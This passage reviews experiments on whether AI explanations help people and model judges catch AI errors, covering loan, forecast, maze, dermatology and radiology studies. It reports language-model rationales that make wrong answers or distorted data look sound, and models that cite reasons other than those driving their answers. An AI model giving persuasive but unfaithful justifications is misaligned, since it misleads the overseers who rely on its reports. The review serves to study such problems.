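Fluent wording may hide errors, but changing the style of justifications did not consistently make them easier to verify in tests by Zhu and colleagues. They had a language model rewrite justifications in numbered steps, in a more professional style or in simpler language, while keeping the final answer the same. On school arithmetic, all three styles lowered balanced verifiability for every model tested, by up to 0.08. On the other benchmarks, the effects were small and mixed.

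Hedging did little better. The researchers ranked responses by the model's own confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. The models' confidence often did not separate right answers from wrong ones. If it had, hedging only some of the responses should have worked best, but in most settings hedging all or none worked at least as well, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

Two methods that brought in new information worked better. For mathematics, the rewriting model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same question and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised balanced verifiability for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks, by 0.024 to 0.083, mostly by exposing wrong answers. It did not work reliably on factual questions, and for one model it lowered the score on a set of questions about common misconceptions by 0.069. The alternative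 answers can all repeat the same misconception, leaving no disagreement to point out.

For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the justification, and the rewritten version had a note beside any claim that was false or that the model could not verify. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. On general knowledge questions, the judges caught 9 to 22 percentage points more of the hard-to-spot errors.

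The second result is less surprising than the first because the judge could read in a note that a claim was false. Anyone with such a reliable fact-checker could also ask it the original question. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what a justification needs than about how to produce one with few resources. Both methods repair a finished answer, whereas other researchers have trained models to write checkable solutions from the start.

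### How closely the judges resembled people

To test whether language models are reasonable substitutes for human readers, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students who had passed a test of mathematics and English. Working without scratch paper or a calculator, each student judged eight competition problems with a justification and eight with only the answer. The researchers measured agreement between students and language models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

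When answers came with justifications, kappa between the language-model judges and people was about 0.50, which would mean agreeing on three cases in four if both called half of the answers correct. When the judges saw only the answer, kappa was 0.07 if they had to reply at once and 0.48 if they could reason first. For the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues therefore let the judges reason about bare answers but not about justified ones. They describe the agreement as high, but "moderate" would be more accurate. They checked it only on mathematics, and it is unknown how closely the judges resemble people on factual questions.

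The justifications did not visibly help the students, who were right 83.6% of the time with only the answer and 80.9% of the time with the justification. With 152 judgements of each kind, the difference is about four judgements, which could easily be chance.

### Explanations of a forecast, including the wrong explanation

Developers also use language models to turn feature attributions into readable paragraphs. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested such paragraphs on forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the paragraphs and served as judges, making 2,730 judgements. In each comparison in the table, the judges had the same data and attribution scores with and without the paragraph.

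| Task | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with a different input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Accept forecasts based on normal data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
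| Reject forecasts based on distorted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. The experiments covered only 60 weeks, so they can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

The second experiment included a placebo, a text the model had written about a different week. Judges who read it were right 45.8% of the time. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues take this to mean that a text raises confidence regardless of its content. The evidence for that is borderline, because the rise with the real text was significant but the rise with the placebo just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051).

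The last two rows of the table show the clearest result. The researchers distorted the records of past electricity use, making them unusually low in winter and high in summer. The forecasting model had not learned from data like this, so its forecasts were unreliable. The language model described the distorted data as if they made sense, and the judges then rejected half as many of the bad forecasts.

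The judges also rejected fewer good forecasts with the text, 1.7% instead of 5%. Applying the standard signal detection formula to these rates gives a sensitivity of 1.12 without the text and 1.09 with it. The judges could tell good forecasts from bad ones about equally well either way, but the text made them less willing to object. The persuasive justification in the loan example had much the same effect on the officer.

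Lukassen and colleagues did not test people. They think the harm could be greater for human readers because fluent writing may sway them more easily, but testing this would require experiments in which people read written rationales.

### The factors a model cites and the factors that drive its answer

When a language model makes the recommendation itself, it can also be asked for its main reasons. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, checked such reasons by experiment. For each of 100 fictional clients, described by 18 features, models had to choose one of 13 financial advisers and name the three features that had mattered most. In a second task, they rated how risky each of 100 prompts was and named its three most important risks. Each prompt contained three or four risky passages.

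The researchers tested how necessary and how sufficient each feature was. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the answer, and sufficient to the extent that the answer stays the same when the model sees only that feature. In the loan example, the missed payment is necessary but not sufficient. Removing it lowers the risk from 42% to 27% and reverses the refusal, but with only the missed payment, the risk would be 35%, which is also below the threshold.

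The table shows how often the strongest feature that a model left out scored higher than the weakest one it cited.

| Task | Measured by necessity | Measured by sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an adviser | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 25.8% | 8.9% |

Features that a model ranked higher tended to have more influence, with average correlations between 0.35 and 0.58. But in the adviser task, the three strongest uncited features had an average necessity of 0.561, nearly as high as the 0.584 average for the three cited ones. A reader of the explanation would not have known about the uncited features. In the risk task, the models cited attempts to bypass safety rules most often, although openly harmful requests had more effect on the score.

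These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each score comes from only three trials, and the adviser task compares the highest-scoring of 15 uncited features with the lowest-scoring of three cited ones, so some uncited features will score higher by chance. The risk task had at most one or two uncited passages to choose from, which partly explains its lower percentages. The averages cover eight sets of results but only five models, because GPT-5.4 appears at four levels of reasoning effort.

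GPT-5.4 chose better reasons when it reasoned more. The share of adviser explanations that left out a stronger feature, as measured by sufficiency, fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning level. In the risk task, that share fell from 25% to 3%. The model's ranking of its three reasons did not improve as steadily.

Pawar and colleagues did not measure whether the advisers suited the clients or whether the explanations helped anyone decide. But a bank could run their necessity test on a live case and show the officer the measured effects instead of the model's own explanation. With 18 features and three trials each, the test would take 54 extra runs.

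## Experiments with non-experts

In most experiments that test explanations on people, researchers recruit participants online, pay them a few dollars and give them a task that needs no training, such as deciding whether a review is positive. The researchers usually choose cases with known answers and randomly assign participants to groups that all judge the same cases. One group works alone, another sees the system's recommendation, and a third sees the recommendation with an explanation. The researchers then compare the groups separately on the cases the system got right and the cases it got wrong. If an explanation helps people catch errors, they should reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones.

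Many earlier experiments reported only overall accuracy and used a system that was much better at the task than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) collected several of these experiments, and the table shows four of them.

| Task | People alone | System alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
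| Guessing whether someone has a high income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every row of the table, people were more accurate with the system than without it, but less accurate than the system alone. Someone who followed the system on a random two thirds of the hotel reviews and used their own judgement on the rest would be right about 75% of the time, so the 74.6% in the table is not evidence that anyone spotted any of the system's errors.

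Researchers can avoid this problem by using a system about as accurate as the participants. If both are right 84% of the time, a person who follows the system at random stays at 84%. To do better, the person has to follow the system more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Highlights from a system no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues ran such an experiment with 1,626 recruits. Each judged 50 beer reviews, judged 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, close to the accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument for the chosen answer, which the researchers wrote themselves because no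 automated method at the time produced reasonable ones.

The comparison group saw the recommendation and the system's confidence in it, but no explanation. On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone and 89% with the recommendation and confidence, achieving complementary performance. People who also saw highlights averaged 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

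Although the average was flat, explaining the system's answer on beer reviews and LSAT questions made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy on the system's errors by 5% compared with showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people found those errors easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have seen the system make obvious mistakes and started to discount its answers.

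The null result does not seem to be due to poor-quality highlights. Some groups saw the most convincing phrases, picked by hand by a researcher, along with evidence for the opposite answer when the system was unsure. On beer reviews, 70% of these participants called the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were no more accurate. Few people seem to have used explanations for checking. The researchers classified a sample of participants' accounts of how they had worked. Among those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, and 5% described using them to check the system's reasoning. Another 9% had used them to skim the text faster.

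### Trusted explanations and noticed errors

Whether people like or trust an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them catch errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content of each was above a given percentage. A simulated system gave recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong. For half of the meals, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half, it showed photographs of four meals rated as similar, whose fat content was known.

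Participants recognised the system's errors better with the photographs, but they trusted and preferred the lists.

This is surprising, because a list of ingredients looks easy to check. In one example, the system had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon, which anyone could have seen by looking at the plate. Perhaps people read the list as a finished argument, while the photographs left them to identify the ingredients and draw their own conclusion. Or people who trusted the photographs less may have rejected more recommendations overall, right and wrong alike. That would raise the error detection rate without making anyone better at telling the two apart.

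In another version of the experiment, 183 people had to predict what the system would decide, a common shortcut for testing explanations. They trusted and preferred the photographs. The prediction task had made them study the explanations closely, whereas people making their own decisions may not. A developer who relied on the shortcut would have been wrong about which explanation users would prefer in practice.

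### Mazes that are hard to solve and easy to check

Fok and Weld's maze example comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 people in all. A simulated system suggested which of four exits could be reached, and it was normally right 80% of the time. For some groups, it also drew its path to the exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

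Vasconcelos and colleagues expected people to weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. If checking takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the answer. The researchers argue that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because they used tasks like this. For example, reading a written argument about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage.

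The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. On small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the drawn path made no difference to overreliance, since people could easily solve them without it. On large mazes (50 by 50 squares), the path reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in overreliance on medium mazes. The estimate showed a reduction, but the data were compatible with no effect.

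A second study described the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of drawing it. People who traced these directions accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the path drawn, on both medium and large mazes. They did no better than people with no explanation. The words and the drawing contained the same information, so the difference in results came from the effort of using it.

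The researchers then made the error as obvious as they could by turning the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong exit, but the group had only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. A program that can detect when its path crosses a wall could also discard the path and look for another, so this version shows more about how people respond to a marked error than about how a real system could mark one.

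In the fourth study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right. One suggestion in four was wrong, so accepting every suggestion cost an average of a quarter of a cent per maze at the low rate and 12.5 cents at the high rate. People overrelied less at the high rate, and the drawn path again reduced overreliance. In the last study, people put a higher financial value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

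These are the best results for explanations among the earlier experiments, but they depend on the task. Every wrong suggestion came with a path that broke a rule everyone knew, whereas the bank's wrong refusal didn't break such a rule.

### Highlighted gender and misplaced overrides

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested what people do when an explanation shows something that looks wrong. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with help from a model whose errors tended to follow gender stereotypes. One group saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools". Another saw highlights on gendered words, such as "he" or "she". A third saw no highlights. The two sets of highlights came from different models, but both models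 gave the same recommendations, so any difference between the first two groups came from the highlights.

Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the system 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. They were right to suspect bias, but suspecting it did not help them identify which recommendations were wrong, and their overrides were no more accurate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

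The explanations changed who suffered from the errors. With gendered words highlighted, participants classed more women as professors, whether or not they were, and the gap in error rates between men and women shrank. With job-related words highlighted, participants followed the stereotype more, for example by classing more men as professors even when they were teachers, and the gap grew. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that the explanations only shifted errors from one group to another, so the smaller gap doesn't show that they helped people find biased decisions.

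The job-related highlights could mislead in a different way, because the model behind them made exactly the same stereotyped errors but nothing on the screen suggested it. A bank that removed sex from its model's inputs but left in features that correlate with sex would produce similarly reassuring explanations.

### Written rationales, plain and persuasive

Language models have since made it easy to replace highlights with paragraphs. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether the tone of these paragraphs matters. Half of its 320 participants predicted whether people earned more than $108,000 a year, and the other half predicted whether students would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o made recommendations, which were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Each task had four groups of 40 people. One group saw only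 the recommendation. The other three also saw a rationale, which the researchers had requested in plain language, in "a persuasive style", or in the style of propaganda with logical fallacies.

The plain rationales were still justifications. For example, the model predicted a high income for a 28-year-old executive who worked only 28 hours a week, and all three rationales explained away her short week. The plain rationale was that executives often receive bonuses and stock options, the persuasive one was that her hourly wage might be high, and the propaganda was that her hours were "a strategic choice".

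The researchers expected more persuasive rationales to make people rely on the model more and decide less accurately, but neither happened. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), nor did the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Reliance rose, but the clearest increase over the model's prediction alone came with the plain rationales. The increase with the persuasive style was borderline, and the propaganda may have put people off.

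People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the gap was largest when they had no rationale. Rationales raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. In another exploratory comparison, 30% of people with only a prediction and 31% of those with a plain rationale scored higher than the model. The shares were 23% and 24% for the two persuasive styles, but this difference could be due to chance.

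In a study of 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) similarly found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent. Readers can check sources, and even those who don't know the subject can see that an inconsistent explanation has something wrong with it.

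Rationales can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People who read the model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve the answers.

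The format of an explanation can matter even when its content stays the same. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw a system's recommendation and decided again. The analysis covered 283 people. The explanations showed feature attributions as coloured highlights in a table, as a bar chart or as a paragraph of text. The accompanying table shows how often people switched to the system's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

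| Participants | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, no previous experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, previous experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

For people without experience with AI, the likelihood ratio of being persuaded by the text was 76.7 ÷ 73.3, or about 1.05, so their decision to switch was almost useless as a sign that the system was right. The researchers did not test these subgroups statistically, and only 74 people saw the text, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Experience with AI may also correlate with other differences, such as education.

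Across all participants, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it. The system was right 73% of the time, so they, too, came close to its accuracy but did not exceed it.

### Explanations that people do not read

The same researchers had planned to exclude careless participants by hiding, inside one of the explanations, an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. But they had not been careless about the task itself, since people who decided quickly were about as accurate as people who took longer.

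The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the system agreed. In general, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the system agreed with them. This saves time when both are right, but when both are wrong, people have the least reason to read the explanation, which is the only thing left on the screen that might reveal the error. For example, a loan officer who already leans towards refusal has little reason to read the explanation when the model also recommends refusal.

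People may also avoid an explanation because of what it might reveal. In the main experiment of Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real $10,000 loan to one of two unemployed borrowers. A model had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Participants were more likely to override the model's recommendation when an explanation revealed that it penalised borrowers who were female or not White. They could often choose whether to see an explanation. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

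Participants who earned a bonus if the borrower repaid were more eager than others to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people with neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' demographic information. These participants seem to have avoided the explanations because they preferred not to learn that a profitable choice was also discriminatory, rather than because they disliked reading explanations in general.

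Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness. A model had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. The amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, even though the explanation should have become more valuable. Participants now knew that if the gap had caused the label, the label was probably wrong. The amount did rise, by 23.7%, but only when someone led them through this reasoning.

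The officer with the bank statement also had to combine an explanation with a fact the model never received. If loan officers treat explanations and their own information as substitutes, as Chan's participants apparently did, the officers who know the most about an applicant may be the least inclined to open the explanation.

### Responsibility shifted to the system

An explanation might also weaken a person's sense that the decision is theirs. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw a model's recommendation and answered again. The recommendation came with feature attributions for 102 of them. The model was normally right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until half of its recommendations were wrong.

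Over 12 cars, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the advice 1.0 times on average, and changed a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The advice did more harm than good, as might be expected from a system no more accurate than a coin toss.

Participants who received explanations rated the system as more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with giving up more right answers. Neither attitude significantly predicted correcting wrong answers. Among people with similar levels of trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the system more transparent gave up fewer right answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people scrutinise the advice but also encourages them to leave the decision to the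 system.

The idea is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The researchers assigned explanations at random but measured the attitudes in a survey after the task, so people who had deferred to the system might have called it competent and responsible to make sense of what they had done. The effect of the explanations was also small. The published correlations imply that people who saw explanations gave up about 0.3 more right answers each and corrected about 0.1 more wrong ones. With 200 participants, either difference could easily be due to chance.

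### Results pooled across experiments

Individual experiments vary a great deal, so pooled results are a useful check. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and systems together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision tasks, and including explanations made no significant difference. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the system, and worse than the system alone when it was more accurate. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that adding explanations to a system's recommendations often did not improve decisions any further.

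These averages are a good reason to doubt that adding an explanation will, by itself, make people more accurate. They are less informative about error detection, which fell in the beer-review task while accuracy stayed about the same. They also mix many designs, whose effects can differ. A path drawn through a large maze made wrong answers much easier to spot, but a list of highlighted words did not.

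### Low stakes and chosen error rates

Researchers can't study how people respond to a system's errors unless it makes some, so they decide how many it makes. The table shows how much their choices varied.

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong recommendations | Feedback after each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,626 | 16% (reviews), 35% (LSAT) | Yes |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 731 | 20–25% | In training only |
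| *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* | 320 | about 24–33% | Yes |
| *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* | 283 | 27% | No |
| Matschak and colleagues | 200 | 50% | No |

The error rate partly determines whether an explanation appears to help. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. With only two options, the effect in percentage points is:

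change in accuracy = 10 × (share of right recommendations − share of wrong recommendations)

Accuracy does not change when half of the recommendations are wrong, but it rises by 6.8 points when 16% are wrong and by 9.6 points when 2% are wrong. The error detection rate falls by 10 points in all three cases. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy could therefore find the same explanation useless or very helpful, depending on the share of wrong recommendations they had chosen.

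Frequent errors may also keep people alert. Someone who sees wrong recommendations for six of 12 cars has good reason to be suspicious of the next one. A loan officer whose model is wrong in 2% of cases sees about one error in 50 files, and might stop looking. In that respect, the experiments could make people seem better at catching errors than they would be at work. The errors were often artificial too. Matschak and colleagues altered their model's inputs because its natural mistakes, which people would face in practice, were rare and hard to detect.

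Small payments could have the opposite effect and exaggerate overreliance. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each correct review, plus a bonus for high scores, and participants in the 2026 rationale experiment received $5 however well they did. The maze study with bonuses suggests that people check more when a right answer is worth more. But Chan's participants avoided explanations more when their income depended on repayment. The effect of higher stakes on checking may depend on what people are paid to achieve. A bank that rewards its officers for speed, or for avoiding defaults, gives them little reason to look for applicants who were wrongly refused.

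These tasks also differ from lending in the feedback people get. People who judged book reviews could learn within minutes that the system made obvious mistakes. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether an approved borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

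## Experiments with clinicians

Most participants in the experiments described so far had little training to check an explanation against, whereas doctors have years of it. The proof by Chacha Chen and colleagues suggests that this knowledge should matter. The experiments with clinicians support this idea less than their headline results suggest, partly because some of the experiments could not measure error detection directly.

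### Written reasons for skin diagnoses

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared lay people with primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department.

The 623 lay people looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about exactly two of them. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, and the other three groups also saw one of these explanations:

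- a heat map of the areas that had contributed to the diagnosis
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the AI had just given
- a rationale in bullet points from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

The researchers gave GPT-4V the other model's diagnosis, whether right or wrong, and asked only for the reasons behind it, so GPT-4V could only justify the diagnosis.

The table shows how much lay people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had seen the AI's output.

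| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The rationale helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. People still did best with it overall because the AI was right in ten of the twelve cases. If these effects stayed the same and the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, people would do better with the diagnosis alone. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, but the gap between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong was significantly wider with the rationale than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.035).

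GPT-4V cited ambiguous signs of disease more often than invented ones, which were rare. For example, when the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person looking at a lopsided mole has no obvious reason to doubt this explanation.

The similar photographs did no better at exposing errors. They always showed the condition the AI had diagnosed, so if it mistook a mole for a melanoma, all three showed melanomas. They therefore could not reveal where the AI had been wrong before, as the past cases in Valerie Chen and colleagues' experiment could.

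### What the physicians' accuracy can show

The 153 physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of many different skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians listed the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases when working alone and in about 33% with the AI.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence, and by 17.7 points when they also saw a rationale. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 points better.

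When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

This may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time cannot lose 21 points of accuracy, as the lay people did. Accuracy also misses some errors when there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, because a physician can replace their own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer and score the same. This can't happen with two options, where anyone who switches to a wrong diagnosis gives up a right one. To measure error detection, the researchers would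 have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues also classed participants as "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. By this measure, 320 medical students who did the same task were about 7 percentage points more deferential than the physicians. But the measure partly reflects skill. Suppose a physician ignores the AI, is right 11.5% of the time, and sees two cases that the AI gets wrong. The physician has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both, and would then usually count as deferential.

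Rejecting good advice seems to have been a larger problem. A physician who copied the AI's diagnosis every time would have been right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only about 33% and included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%. People who reject that much right advice will also reject some wrong advice, even if they can't tell the two apart. The knee radiologists studied by Campagner and colleagues had a similar problem.

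The rationale did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with it than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08). The improvement held even when the AI was wrong. This could help in practice, because doctors who recognize when they may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

A list of visible signs also resembles the "basis" that the FDA wants clinicians to be able to review independently, but these physicians may often have known too little dermatology to review it.

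### Judging before or after the AI

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half made a diagnosis first, then saw the output and could change their answer. The other half saw the output from the start, then reconsidered the case with the output hidden.

Final accuracy was almost the same whether or not participants saw the AI first, both for lay people (p = 0.65) and for physicians (p = 0.57). Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that read rationales. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance. But the study split 153 physicians across eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to only three or four people.

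Showing the AI's output late may also make good advice less useful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Forming a judgement first may protect people from bad advice by making them less open to any advice, including good advice.

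### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues' own experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, reached a more favourable conclusion about rationales. It involved 101 radiologists in the United States, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

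- The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 63 words.
- The differential diagnosis listed five possible diagnoses, from most to least likely, with a short comment on each. It averaged 209 words.
- The step-by-step explanation gave one diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it, in about 189 words.

GPT-4's accuracy depended on the format, and the researchers left its mistakes in. In the table, "followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first one if it gave a list. The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.

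| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control group | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the control group. It also beat the standard-output group by 7.2 points (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

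The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard output, which explained almost nothing, and both groups detected roughly 70% of the errors.

The advantage over the standard output must therefore have other sources. One is better advice, because GPT-4 diagnosed one more patient in 20 correctly when it reasoned step by step. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so this improvement could raise their accuracy by up to about 4.5 percentage points. They also followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often when they could read the reasoning.

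Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from that of the advice's quality. The step-by-step group kept its advantage in a statistical model that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But among patients for whom GPT-4 had been equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage. That comparison leaves out many of the harder cases, where an explanation might matter most. The evidence that the format itself helps, apart from the quality of the advice, is therefore suggestive at best. In all groups, the radiologists were less accurate than GPT-4 alone, so no format produced complementary performance.

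The poor result for lists is more striking, because doctors routinely use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too soon. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Radiologists still mostly followed the wrong first choice.

One case suggests a reason. A woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. The correct diagnosis was melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, with "metastatic carcinoma" first and melanoma missing. It called the first the "best fit" and gave reasons why each of the other four was less likely, so the list was in effect an argument for that diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options also makes a list seem complete, as the pruned fault tree seemed complete to the car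 mechanics.

The comparison with lists is also limited because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and the figure for the step-by-step explanation comes from only four wrong diagnoses. Some errors may have been easier to spot than others.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The rationale was the least helpful display for physicians in the dermatology study and the most helpful in the radiology study. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers produced the rationale. In the dermatology study, Xu and colleagues kept the AI's diagnosis the same and added reasons afterwards, so their comparison isolates the effect of the text. In the radiology study, Spitzer and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, which also changed its diagnosis, usually for the better. Their result could help a hospital choose the way of prompting GPT-4 that leads to the best decisions, but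 it is weaker evidence about whether reading the reasons helps.

Another difference is that the radiologists were working in their own specialty, whereas the primary care physicians were doing a dermatologist's job from a photograph, without the patient's history. A specialist may be able to use an explanation to check the model's answer even when a generalist couldn't tell whether the same explanation was right.

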